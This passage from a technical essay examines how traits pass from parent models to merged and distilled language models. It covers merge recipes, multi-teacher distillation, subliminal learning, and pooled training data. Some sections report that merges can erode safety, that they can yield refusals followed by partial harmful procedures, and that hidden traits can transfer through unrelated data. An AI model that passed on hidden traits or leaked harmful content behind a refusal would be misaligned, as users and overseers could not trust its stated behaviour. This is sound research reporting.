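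In layer stacking, the developer copies whole layers from the parents and places them in sequence, often making a model deeper than either parent. If a 48-layer child takes 24 layers from A and 24 from B, counting layers gives each parent a share of one half, although each layer comes entirely from one parent. Some layers receive input from a layer they never trained with, so a trait that depended on several layers working together could disappear even if all those layers were copied. If a developer deepens a model by repeating its own layers, the original model has a share of 1 in the child, even though the child may behave quite differently.

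### Does a weight of 0.3 pass on 30 per cent of a trait?

Suppose a behaviour depends on the product of two weights, both 0 in the base and 1 in a fine-tune. A merge that gives the fine-tune a share of 0.3 has 0.3 in both places. Their product is 0.09, so a 30 per cent share of the weights produces 9 per cent of the behaviour. A second fine-tune with −1 in both places also has a product of 1, so it behaves identically to the first. But an equal merge of the two fine-tunes has 0 in both places and behaves like the base. Real networks also multiply weights, across many layers and with further non-linear steps in between.

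Choudhary and colleagues showed how far a merged model's traits can depart from its recipe. They fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small Google model, in two ways. One fine-tune learned to grade the harmfulness of medical prompts on a four-level scale. The other learned to refuse harmful prompts, including jailbreaks, which are written to get around a model's safety training. The team then merged the two with equal recipe weights. The last column below gives the merged model's position between its parents, where 0 per cent means it matched the refusing parent and 100 per cent means it matched the grading parent.

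| Test | Grading parent | Refusing parent | Linear merge | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm graded correctly | 77.0% | 0.8% | 12.7% | 16% |
| Jailbreaks refused | 0.8% | 88.0% | 81.1% | 8% |
| Harmless prompts answered | 100.0% | 73.8% | 81.0% | 27% |

Judging by the recipe, every row would be 50 per cent. SLERP gave nearly the same results as linear averaging. TIES, alone or combined with DARE, produced models that refused 82 to 85 per cent of jailbreaks and graded fewer than 1 per cent of prompts correctly. Random guessing among four levels would get about a quarter right, so many of these models' answers were probably refusals or other replies without a grade.

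Choudhary and colleagues attribute this to how far each fine-tune had moved from the base. The refusing fine-tune had trained on about 262,000 examples and the grading one on about 9,000, and the first had moved much further. To test their explanation, they retrained the refusing model on 9,000 examples and merged again. Jailbreak refusal in the linear merge dropped to 58.8 per cent, as they predicted, but correct grading did not recover, at 10.5 per cent. Only the combination of DARE and TIES behaved differently, with 20.0 per cent correct grading and 29.2 per cent refusal. They read these results as causal support for their account, but the support seems fairly weak, because the retrained model was already a poorer refuser before merging and three of the four methods still lost the grading ability. Scaling the two original task vectors to the same length before merging would be a cleaner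 test, which they leave to future work. They also studied only one small model and one pair of parents.

They also looked for the attention heads, small units within the attention layers, that each model needed for its task. The merged models needed 49 to 65 per cent of the heads that the grading parent needed, but none graded more than 12.9 per cent of prompts correctly. Counting inherited components can therefore mislead in the same way as counting weights.

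An analyst who wants to know what merging does to honesty should keep the recipe weights in the parentage table and report these observed positions separately. Putting the observed positions in the table would make the transmission term useless, because every merge that scored between its two parents would appear to have perfect transmission. For example, Y scores 0.70, a third of the way from B (0.60) to A (0.90). With shares of 1/3 for A and 2/3 for B, its predicted score is also 0.70, so merging appears to have changed nothing. The loss of 0.05 moves into the selection term, as if the developer had chosen to use less of A.

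### Separate skills and conflicting conventions

In *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, the biologist Giorgio Gilestro studied when merging preserves the parents' abilities. He trained three specialists on a frozen Qwen2.5 base model, one each for list puzzles, string puzzles and arithmetic. Each had its own adapter, a small set of extra weights. He compared averaging the adapters with routing, which keeps the specialists intact and sends each question to the one trained for it. Under routing, a single specialist produces each answer, so that parent has a share of 1 in it.

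On hard tasks with a seven-billion-parameter base, the averaged model scored 0.41, the same as the best single specialist, while routing scored 0.50. Gilestro repeated the training with three random seeds, and routing scored higher each time. The gap was wider on a different base with 1.7 billion parameters, where averaging scored 0.17 and routing 0.33. Averaging three adapters cuts each specialist's changes to a third, which lowers performance most when the base can't do the task unaided. On easier tasks, which the larger base could mostly do alone, averaging and routing did equally well.

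Some merged models scored higher than all their parents. Across the three task families combined, merged specialists scored 0.65 and the best parent 0.59 with a base model of half a billion parameters (five seeds). The scores were 0.87 and 0.81 with the seven-billion base (three seeds), and 0.66 and 0.61 with the unrelated 1.7-billion base (five seeds). With the half-billion base, the evidence is weaker for plain averaging than for TIES, because averaging beat the best parent in four of the five seeds and the difference was not statistically significant.

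No parent was good at all three tasks, so a merge could beat every parent overall by keeping a good part of each skill, without learning anything new. But positive shares that add up to one cannot predict a score above the best parent's, so the excess has to be counted as a gain in transmission.

Gilestro then investigated why merges fail. He began with pairs of small image classifiers, measuring how much worse the average of two networks performed than the originals. For two networks trained on the same task from different random starts, the gap was 0.04, and it fell to 0.001 after he renumbered and rescaled their internal units to match. This mismatch between units is the same problem as in the two identical fine-tunes with opposite signs, and it can be fixed. When he taught the two networks different labels for the same images, the gap was 0.50 and matching the units made no difference.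 As the fraction of classes with conflicting labels rose, the merged network's accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.03. He ran three replicates of these comparisons.

Distance between two networks did not by itself damage the merged model. Gilestro trained pairs of networks on different classes for up to 6.4 times as long as their original training. Each network forgot the other's classes and scored about 0.50, but the model made by averaging them scored 0.955 no matter how far apart they had moved.

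Gilestro found the same pattern in language models, with three seeds. Two specialists learned opposite conventions for an ambiguous request, such as sorting a list without being told the direction. When the conventions fully conflicted, the merged models scored 0.02, 0.12 and 0.16 on these questions, while the parents scored 0.23 to 0.25. The absolute fall was modest because the parents also scored low, but every merge did worse than both parents. By contrast, when he trained specialists in separate skills for twelve passes through their data instead of one, their merges improved from 0.76 to 0.95.

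In a further test he built 39 pairs of specialists, from 13 training conditions with three seeds each, and tried to predict how much each merge would lose. The parents' rate of disagreement on the same questions had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the loss. The distance between their weights had no detectable association with it. Similarity in the direction of their changes looked like the best predictor at first, with a correlation of 0.60, but this fell to 0.03 once he added pairs that had trained on the same prompts without conflicting. The sample was too small to show that any predictor was significantly better than another.

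This matters for values because models with different values will often answer the same prompt differently. One may refuse a request that the other carries out, or admit a mistake that the other hides. Such pairs resemble Gilestro's conflicting specialists more than his puzzle solvers. His account may also explain part of what Choudhary and colleagues found. Their two fine-tunes had learned incompatible responses to harmful prompts, one grading them and the other refusing them, while their task vectors were almost at right angles, with a cosine of 0.011. The prompts overlapped only partially, since the graded ones were medical and the refused ones were not, but such a conflict would explain why matching the amounts of training data did not restore the grading ability.

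### Safety and personality after merging

An early paper on safety in merges, "One bad model spoils the bunch" (Hammoud and others, 2024), reported that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones could compromise the safety of the result. In Choudhary's merges, however, the refusing parent dominated. Together, these findings give no reason to expect either the safer or the less safe parent to prevail in general.

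Merging a safety-trained model with its own base gives a simpler comparison. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) varied the mix from 0.1 to 0.9 for a 12-billion-parameter Gemma and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen. As the base's share rose, scores on a test of toxic text got worse and then levelled off near the base's own score, at about 43 to 60 per cent. Over the flat part of the curve, the merged model still got some of its weights from the safety-trained parent but retained little of that parent's advantage. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge barely changed throughout, with Qwen staying between 60 and 62 per cent. When the parents hardly differ on a trait, as seems to be the case here, an error in their shares affects the analysis little.

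The paper also argues that such a merge is inherently at least as safe as the base alone. That was roughly true in these tests, but averaging does not guarantee it, since Gilestro's conflicting merges fell below both parents.

The same idea can help repair a model. Fine-tuning a model for a practical task often weakens its safety training. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) reports that merging the fine-tuned model with the version from before fine-tuning reduces this loss while still improving performance on the task. In a parentage table, the earlier model is then both a parent of the merge and, through the fine-tuned model, a grandparent. An analyst who recorded only the fine-tuned model as a parent would wrongly credit it with the recovered safety.

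A single safety score can miss part of what a merged model inherits. *AlignMerge* (2025) describes responses that open with a refusal and then give general strategies or partial procedures for the harmful task. These responses keep the form of the safe parent's answer without its substance, and a toxicity classifier may not flag them. In other cases, simple merges refuse harmless requests, such as questions about basic medical triage. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, adds that a merged model's safety may vary with the capability involved, and recommends checking it across capability levels as well as overall. An honesty test for a population study would need similar care, because a merged model might inherit honesty about facts from one parent and a habit of flattering users from another.

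Personality seems to follow recipe weights more closely, at least when a developer adds one trait at a time. Sun and colleagues multiplied each personality vector by coefficients from 0.1 to 2.0, and the trait's score correlated with the coefficient at above 0.9. Agreeableness scores ranged from 1.1 to 4.9 on the five-point scale. The high correlation shows that larger coefficients reliably produced higher scores, but it doesn't show that a coefficient of 0.3 produced 30% of the change. For example, the openness fine-tune already scored the maximum of 5.0, so doubling its vector could not have raised the score.

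Adding vectors for all five traits at once lowered the average correlation to about 0.58. The vectors overlapped and interfered with one another. Applying DARE before adding them raised the correlation to about 0.65. So the effect of a recipe weight depends on which other parents are in the merge, and an estimate from two-parent merges may not hold for larger ones.

### What happens when people merge public models

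Most of these experiments used parents that researchers had trained for the experiment. Hitit and colleagues instead took four Llama and Qwen base models and twelve public fine-tunes of each, made for a wide range of purposes. They merged random sets of two to twelve fine-tunes using six methods and tested the merged models on sixteen standard benchmarks.

Only a quarter of the fine-tunes beat their own base on average accuracy, and the typical fine-tune was about one point worse. Task arithmetic was the only merging method that reliably improved on the base. Its gain with twelve parents was about one point. For three of the four bases, it also beat the best single fine-tune once it combined enough fine-tunes. Two newer methods that moved the weights much further from the base did worse as the number of parents grew, and one lost more than five points with twelve parents.

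Its settings help explain why TIES stayed close to the base's performance. Hitit and colleagues kept the largest 10 per cent of each fine-tune's changes and multiplied the result by 0.1. By their formula, the fine-tunes' shares, averaged over all positions in the network, total at most 0.01, leaving the base at least 0.99. The 0.01 figure understates the fine-tunes' influence because the changes kept are the largest, but a list of twelve parents with equal recipe weights would be far more misleading.

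The benchmarks mostly measured knowledge and reasoning. Only TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, comes close to measuring honesty, so the study can't show how public merges affect values. The study does give a reason to include the base model in the parentage table even when the recipe assigns it no weight, because the merged model may resemble the base more than any other ancestor.

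## Parentage of models distilled from several teachers

A merged model gets everything from its parents' weights, while a distilled student usually has two kinds of parent. Its initialisation parent is the model whose weights it starts from, and its other parents are its teachers. Z's initialisation parent is C, and its teacher is A.

Developers choose numbers for the teachers, such as loss weights or prompt counts, but no comparable number exists for the starting weights. An analyst who fills in Z's column using only the training record will therefore tend to give A all the credit.

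### Averaging the teachers

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each position it gives every possible token a probability, and distillation adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teachers'. With several teachers, a common loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) is:

L(θ) = Σ αₖ KL(pₖ ‖ p_θ)

θ is the student's weights, pₖ is the probabilities from teacher k, and p_θ is the student's own probabilities. The loss weights αₖ sum to one. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and positive otherwise.

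*X-Token* (2026) adds up a weighted loss for each teacher in this way, while *Collaborative Distillation Strategies for Parameter-Efficient Language Model Deployment* (2025) averages the teachers' probabilities and trains the student on the average. With the KL above, the two approaches train the student identically, because their losses differ only by an amount that does not depend on the student.

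Even in this simple case, where the loss weight is the obvious parentage share, equal weights need not put the student halfway between two teachers. Suppose a model can either admit a mistake or hide it, and one teacher admits it with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.3. Equal loss weights give the student a target of 0.6, which is halfway. But many methods reverse the divergence and use KL(p_θ ‖ pₖ). The best student then matches the teachers' geometric mean, rescaled to sum to one, and admits the mistake with probability 0.66.

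The weight given to each teacher can also change from one prompt to the next. *Adaptive Weighting in Knowledge Distillation* (2026) objects to equal weights because they dilute a confident teacher's prediction with an uncertain one's. *X-Token* tried giving more weight to confident teachers, but simple fixed weights worked best. If the weights vary, the analyst needs their average over all of training.

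Developers often add a loss for ordinary training examples. If those examples are human writing and account for a quarter of the total loss, the teachers' shares add up to only three quarters.

A student's starting weights can still affect its behaviour after distillation, even though the loss has no term for them. They would have no lasting effect if the student could match its target on every possible prompt, but real training stops well short of that.

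### One teacher for each domain

Averaging teachers makes little sense when they are good at different things. *Drive-KD* (2026) trains a model for autonomous driving from three teachers, one each for perception, reasoning and planning. Each teacher has a loss weight of 0.8 on examples from its own domain, where the other two have 0.1 each.

If the domains supply equal numbers of examples, every teacher has an average share of one third. That average would be misleading for a test that covers only some of the domains. Suppose 60 per cent of an honesty test covers reasoning and 40 per cent covers planning. The reasoning teacher's share is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52, the planning teacher's is 0.38, and the perception teacher's is 0.10. So the parentage table for honesty can differ from the table for another trait, even though the developer trained the student only once.

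This calculation assumes that training in one domain affects the student's honesty only in that domain. A similar assumption may be nearly true for skills such as planning, but it is less plausible for honesty, because a coding teacher that admits when its program has failed could also make the student more candid in other domains.

### Teachers that grade the student's own answers

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the training text. A teacher then computes the probability it would have given to each token, and the student's weights move towards the teacher's probabilities. Xiaomi used a version with many teachers for MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion parameters. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, describe the pipeline in three stages:

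1. The developer fine-tunes a base model on example answers from many domains.
2. Copies of that model become specialist teachers through reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Each copy trains in one domain, such as mathematics or software engineering.
3. A further copy of the first-stage model becomes the student. It answers prompts from all the domains, and each answer goes to the teacher for its domain.

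In the simplest version, the training signal for a token is log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability). If the student gives a token a probability of 0.1 and the teacher gives it 0.4, the signal is +1.39 and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.05 instead, the signal is −0.69 and training makes it less likely. The signal is zero when the two probabilities are equal.

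Ma and colleagues tested the method on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, with scores scaled so that 0 matches the student before this last stage and 1 matches the specialist teachers. The distilled student scored 0.94. Reinforcement learning on all domains together scored 0.88, and merging the teachers scored 0.33 with equal averaging and 0.86 with task arithmetic. Other developers have since adopted the approach. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 among the models that use it.

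The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) gives the student's scores before and after distillation. The last column below shows how far the student's score moved towards the best teacher's.

| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME 2025) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 | 104% |
| Software repair (SWE-Bench Verified) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 | 88% |
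| Web research (BrowseComp) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 | 32% |

Routing uses only the domain's teacher in every row, but the student moved much less in web research than in mathematics. When the student scores higher than the teacher, the gain may not come from the teacher, because Xiaomi's method by default also rewards the student for good outcomes, independently of any teacher.

On several general tests, the best teacher was the student's own earlier version. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) explains that the later MiMo-V2.5 uses a frozen copy of the student as an anchor, to limit drift on prompts where the other teachers would push it toward unfamiliar outputs. The initialisation parent in such a pipeline is also a teacher, so the analyst should record it in both roles.

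Xiaomi's specialist training also covered safety alignment. If a safety teacher grades only the answers to safety prompts, it does not directly shape how the student behaves while writing code or searching the web. A population study that tested honesty in those settings would have to trace the student's honesty to other teachers.

### Prompt share and token share

When prompts are routed to different teachers, the simplest way to measure a teacher's share is the fraction of prompts sent to it. *Open-MOPD* (Gao, Chi and colleagues, 2026) found that this measure can be badly wrong. The study distilled a three-billion-parameter student from teachers for mathematics, coding and instruction following. Instruction-following prompts made up 20.3 per cent of the total, but their answers were short and supplied only 0.99 per cent of the tokens that trained the student.

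The student learned less from that teacher. It scored 6.16 points lower on instruction following than a student trained with that teacher alone, while the corresponding shortfall in mathematics was 1.89 points. Gao and colleagues then balanced the tokens, gave more training to the domains furthest behind, and recalculated out-of-date training signals. With all three changes, the student recovered 83.4 per cent of the specialists' gains, up from 35.6 per cent.

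Whether tokens or prompts are the right unit depends on how the loss is averaged. Ma and colleagues' loss averages over the tokens within each answer first, so a short answer counts as much as a long one. Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes*, average over all tokens in a batch. If half the prompts get answers of 100 tokens and the other half get answers of 9,900, the first method gives each half a 50 per cent share, and the second gives them 1 and 99 per cent.

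Even a correct token share measures only how much of the training a teacher supervised, and a teacher that agrees with the student at every token changes nothing. Gao and colleagues found that the teachers' training signals shrank at different rates as the student caught up with each teacher, so signals that were balanced at first became unbalanced within tens of steps.

In some newer methods, a teacher can also affect the student's behaviour in a domain where its official share is zero. In *Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision* (2026), for example, teachers from other domains assess the same answer, and their assessments limit how the student's weights may change.

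### Teachers that share the student's base

Xiaomi's specialists and their student start from the same model. To test whether this matters, Ma and colleagues replaced the mathematics teacher with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger model that is better at mathematics. Before distillation, the student solved 45.4 per cent of the AIME 2025 problems. It solved 51.5 per cent after distillation with the original teacher, but only 45.6 per cent with Qwen3. On the 2026 problems, Qwen3 lowered the student's score from 54.5 to 51.6 per cent, and in a variant that used each teacher's 64 most likely tokens, the student solved fewer than 1 per cent of either set.

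Ma and colleagues blame the distance between the two models' probabilities, which at the start was almost five times as large for the outsider. The outsider also differed in size and training, so the experiment doesn't show that common descent made the difference. But it does show that a teacher's test score can be a poor guide to what a given student will learn from that teacher.

For closely related teachers, there is a mathematical link to merging. Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *A Fisher-Geometric View of Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, expand the reverse divergence around each teacher's weights. At those weights the divergence and its slope are both zero, so the first term that remains is quadratic:

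L(θ) ≈ ½ Σ pₖ (θ − Wₖ)ᵀFₖ(θ − Wₖ)

Here pₖ is the weight of teacher k's domain and Wₖ is the teacher's weights. Fₖ, the Fisher matrix, measures how sharply the teacher's output probabilities respond to small changes in its weights. The student that minimises this loss is a weighted average of the teachers:

θ* = (Σ pₖFₖ)⁻¹ Σ pₖFₖWₖ

A teacher's share is therefore a matrix. For example, a weight might be 1.0 in one teacher and 0 in another, with each teacher supplying half the prompts. If the first teacher's outputs are nine times as sensitive to that weight, the student's weight is 0.9. The first teacher's share is then 90 per cent at that position, but it might be 10 per cent at another. As with TIES, one number per parent can only summarise shares that vary across the network.

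The starting weights are absent from this formula only because it assumes that the training prompts determine every weight. If changing some combination of weights has no effect on the model's output for any training prompt, the Fisher matrices are zero for that combination, and training leaves it as it was in the initialisation parent. Z could therefore imitate A closely on prompts like those in its training and still behave like C on others.

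Liu and colleagues used the theory to build a merge without further training, choosing one coefficient per teacher. The merge averaged 32.5 on Gao's benchmark, compared with 30.9 for a student distilled for 600 steps. This supports treating merging and distillation as closely related when the teachers are close and the coefficients are well chosen. Ma and colleagues got 0.33 from equal averaging, which shows how much the result depends on the coefficients.

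A shared base can also make the division of credit irrelevant. Suppose last year's survey included the first-stage model of a pipeline like Xiaomi's, but not the specialist teachers, which the developer used only internally. The student descends from the first-stage model both directly and through every teacher, so the first-stage model gets a share of 1 however the analyst splits the credit between start and teachers. The split matters for Z because A and C were separate members of last year's population. Pipelines with a single base can have outside ancestors too. For example, Ma and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, to write some of the first-stage training answers.

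### How much of the start survives

Chang and colleagues measure most directly what starting weights contribute. Their teachers were five specialist models, one for each of five domains, all derived from the same vision-language base. One student started from the base and another from an equal merge of the specialists. The merged student averaged 9.5 points more than the base student before distillation, and was still 3.3 points ahead after 50 updates with the same teachers. The base student needed 200 updates to reach the score the merged student had before any distillation.

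The lead did not shrink in every domain. In locating items on a computer screen, it fell from 25.7 points before distillation to 2.0 after, so the teachers almost eliminated the difference between the starting models. In embodied understanding, which concerns acting in physical space, it rose from 3.3 points to 4.4. An estimate of the initialisation parent's share based on one domain would therefore be badly wrong for the other, and the figures for both would probably change with longer training.

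The starting weights can matter this much even when the teachers are the same because, as Chang and colleagues point out, a student in on-policy distillation learns from its own responses. Its starting weights therefore affect the text that the teachers grade. If C hardly ever admits mistakes, a student that starts from C will write few admissions for A to reinforce. A student that already admitted some of its mistakes would give A more of them to reinforce.

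With a merged start, the specialists first contribute weights and then act as teachers. *P²-MOPD* (2026) learns how much of each specialist's weights to mix in while the student is training. *No Pain, More Gain* (2026) starts from a merge and adds more of a specialist's task vector whenever the student lags in that domain. Adding the same total amounts all at once, either before or after distillation, worked less well. So the result can depend on when each parent contributed, which even a complete list of how much each contributed can leave out.

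### Traits that pass through unrelated data

All these methods assume that a student learns from a teacher what the training text is about. In 2025, Cloud and others reported that a student also learned something the text was not about, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a design in which the experimenter tells a teacher model that it is obsessed with, for example, cats, and asks it to continue sequences of numbers. A student then trains on the numbers, which never mention cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes answers that it is the cat. Cloud and others found the effect in GPT-4o, models of the GPT-4.1 class and a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model.

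They also proved a theorem about a single step of training, which explains why shared starting weights help. Suppose teacher and student both start at θ₀, and learning the trait moves the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On an unrelated prompt, the teacher's output changes by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of slopes of the output with respect to the weights. The student takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's. With a step size of η, its weights move by ηJᵀJΔ. To see whether this is in the teacher's direction, take the product with Δ:

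Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The result can't be negative, and it is positive whenever the teacher's change affects its output on that prompt. If the teacher learned the trait by its own small gradient step, the student's step also reduces the teacher's loss on the trait, even though the student has seen no examples of the trait.

For instance, suppose a model has two weights and its output on number prompts is their sum. Learning the trait changes the teacher's weights by (0.3, −0.1), so its output rises by 0.2. Training the student on that rise alone increases both of its weights by 0.2η. The first weight moves in the same direction as the teacher's and the second in the opposite direction, but the dot product of the two updates is still positive, at 0.04η. If the student and teacher had started from different weights, the gap between their outputs would also reflect every other difference between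 the models, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) stresses that the theorem covers only the first step near the shared start, and that a teacher that has moved further from that start may pass on a smaller fraction of its change. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, followed a small image classifier throughout training. The student's updates stayed weakly but consistently aligned with the trait, and this alignment helped cause the transfer.

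Researchers disagree about whether a shared start is strictly necessary. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) says it is, but Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found exceptions in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They gave small Pythia and OLMo models a preference for an animal and trained students on numbers those models generated. They counted a run as a transfer if the student was more likely to name the animal than any of the control students were, which had trained on numbers from unbiased models. The rises below are medians among those runs, in percentage points.

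| Teacher and student | Pythia: runs with transfer | Rise | OLMo: runs with transfer | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Same random start, different data | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Different random start, same data | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

The random start is a model's weights before any training. "Different data" means the same text in a different order for the Pythia models, but different collections of text for the OLMo models. Some transfer occurred in every row, but far more occurred when teacher and student were copies of one trained model, as is the case for two fine-tunes of the same base. Sharing only the random start increased transfer in Pythia but apparently not in OLMo.

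In on-policy distillation, students wrote ordinary text and learned from the teacher's full probabilities. Here, by contrast, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and transfer was not consistently stronger between copies of one model. This is probably because the teacher gives some probability to the word "bear" even in text about something else. When Tang and colleagues limited the loss to the teacher's most likely tokens and excluded animal names, transfer between copies of one model fell sharply, and almost none remained from a smaller Pythia to a larger one. So unrelated models can pass on preferences in this setting, but perhaps mostly through the probabilities of words that name the preferred thing.

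Tang and colleagues also found that teaching well and learning well are separate abilities. The 160-million-parameter Pythia passed its preference to every larger Pythia up to 2.8 billion parameters, but acquired little from any of them. The researchers then trained students from many stages of one model's history with teachers from many other stages. Multiplying a teacher factor by a student factor, with a correction for how close the two stages were, described most of the results and explained 95 to 98 per cent of the variation in Pythia.

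When transfer is the product of a teacher factor and a student factor, it can't be divided into a part due to each. If the student factor is zero, nothing transfers from any teacher, and doubling either factor doubles the transfer. So a share for A estimated from students starting at C would not apply to students starting elsewhere.

A student may also pick up a trait that differs from its teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) measured transfer from each teacher trait to each student answer, and found that it was sometimes stronger for a related trait than for the teacher's own. If values transfer in the same way, an honesty test could miss part of what A passed on to Z.

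There is still little evidence about values themselves. Most of these experiments concern favourite animals, and *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that they usually can't distinguish a student that has come to like owls from one in which the idea of an owl has become more prominent. It is also unclear how general the effect is. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, but Tang and colleagues also observed transfer when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model.

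### An experiment on Z

Z's honesty score of 0.60 is halfway between C's and A's, but this doesn't establish that C and A had equal influence. Z could also have reached 0.60 if A had little influence and the training prompts encouraged candour. To tell which explanation is right, the developer would have to repeat the training with a different teacher or a different starting point.

Swapping A for an unrelated model would change two things at once, because the new teacher would differ from A both in honesty and in how easily C's copy could learn from it. It would be better to fine-tune A to be somewhat less honest and C to be somewhat more honest, changing as little else as possible. The developer could then train a student from each combination, with the same prompts and number of updates, and repeat each run several times with different random seeds. Invented results might look like this:

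| | Teacher: A (0.90) | Teacher: less honest A (0.70) |
|---|---|---|
| Start: C (0.30) | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Start: more honest C (0.50) | 0.62 | 0.48 |

Lowering A's honesty by 0.20 lowers the student's by 0.14, while raising C's by 0.20 raises the student's by only 0.02. The effect of A, the teacher, is seven times that of C, the model the student started from, so A is the better parent to credit. Rescaling the two effects to sum to one gives A a share of 0.875. With this share, the selection term in the earlier equation for Z is +0.025.

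Suppose the bottom-right student scores 0.56 instead of 0.48. With the less honest teacher, a more honest start then adds 0.10 to the score instead of 0.02, so the effect of the start depends on the teacher. A's share is still 0.875 if the analyst uses the responses around Z. If the analyst averages the responses over the whole table, A's share falls to 0.625 and the selection term becomes −0.025. Both shares come from the same four students, so the analyst needs a rule about which comparisons count to choose between them.

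The developer should also test the students on prompts unlike those in training, where C's weights may have more influence. To check for subliminal transfer, the developer could train two more students from C on prompts unrelated to honesty, one with A as the teacher and the other with the less honest version. If their honesty scores still differed, A would belong in Z's column even if the developer had filtered every mention of honesty out of the training data.

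## Models trained on pooled outputs of unknown origin

Z had one teacher, and its developer knew which model that was. Many developers instead train on text from dozens of models, often collected by somebody else, and for some of that text nobody recorded which model produced it.

Part of this text comes from datasets that people build for the purpose. UltraFeedback, an older example that *AIR* (2025) describes, has 63,967 prompts and about 256,000 answers from models including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Falcon and various LLaMA models. Other text comes from chat logs such as WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots. Dataset builders often want only the people's questions from it. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) took prompts from WildChat, had 17 models answer them, and tried to keep ChatGPT's original replies out.

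Developers also collect machine-written text from the web, whether they want it or not. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable pages had AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that the proportion was growing faster each year. Knowing that a page contains such text is not enough to identify the model that wrote it.

### A dataset with named sources

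Some builders do list their sources. NVIDIA's *Build Custom Reasoning Models with Advanced, Open Post-Training Datasets* describes Llama-Nemotron, a 2025 dataset of roughly 30 million examples, and gives a count for each source model. The shares below are calculated from those counts.

| Source model | Samples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 19,840,970 | 64.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | 8,917,167 | 28.8% |
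| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,212,994 | 3.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct | 464,658 | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 420,021 | 1.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct | 71,748 | 0.2% |
| Mixtral-8x22B-Instruct-v0.1 | 31,426 | 0.1% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct | 31,218 | 0.1% |
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Feedback/Edit/Select | 22,644 | 0.1% |

This list has problems as a column in a parentage table. Its counts add up to 31.0 million, while NVIDIA's counts by subject add up to 30.3 million, perhaps because some samples appear under two models. The list also puts every mathematics sample under Qwen-2.5-Math, but NVIDIA names three models that wrote solutions when it describes how it made those samples. One of the three, QwQ-32B, is missing from the list.

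Models also shaped the data in ways other than writing answers. Qwen-2.5-32B has a share of 0.2 per cent, but it extracted the mathematics problems from forum posts and turned proof questions into questions with a definite answer. A reward model's scores determined which chat answers were kept. When a forum post gave no final answer to a problem, NVIDIA kept the solutions that agreed with the majority, so each model's solutions affected which of the other models' solutions were kept.

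Selection matters even more in preference data, which pairs a better answer with a worse one. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Swiss project built such a dataset for its 70-billion-parameter model. The researchers had 24 models answer each prompt, and one of them, Qwen3-235B, scored all the answers for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. They kept the best and worst answers to each prompt and trained their model to favour the best. The resulting 245,898 pairs used about 8 per cent of the 6.2 million scored answers.

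The small model EuroLLM-1.7B wrote 37.5 per cent of the rejected answers and 0.07 per cent of the preferred ones. It supplied 18.8 per cent of all the answers in the dataset, more than any other model, although the training pushed Apertus away from almost everything EuroLLM wrote. Qwen3-235B, which judged the answers, also wrote 21.6 per cent of the preferred ones, and Xu and colleagues say they can't rule out that it favoured its own. Its judgements also influenced every pair in which it had written neither answer.

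### Why nobody can count the parents

Most datasets have a longer history than these lists show. Xu and colleagues took their prompts from Dolci-Instruct-DPO. Some of that dataset's prompts came from UltraFeedback, which included some from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with GPT-4. Xu and colleagues discarded the old answers and kept only the prompts. Other dataset builders keep the answers but change them. According to *OpenDataArena* (2025), most new open datasets rework older ones by rewriting examples, combining several into one, filtering them, or having a stronger model answer them again. When one model rewrites another's answer, both are in some sense its author, and no record shows how much each contributed.

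A model's answers can affect which other answers pass a filter, even if its own are discarded. In *TaP* (2025), 65 models answer each prompt. The pipeline sorts the answers into five clusters and keeps one from each, choosing GPT-4's answer from the cluster that contains it. The student is not trained on the other 60 answers, but they helped set the cluster boundaries and so affected which five were kept.

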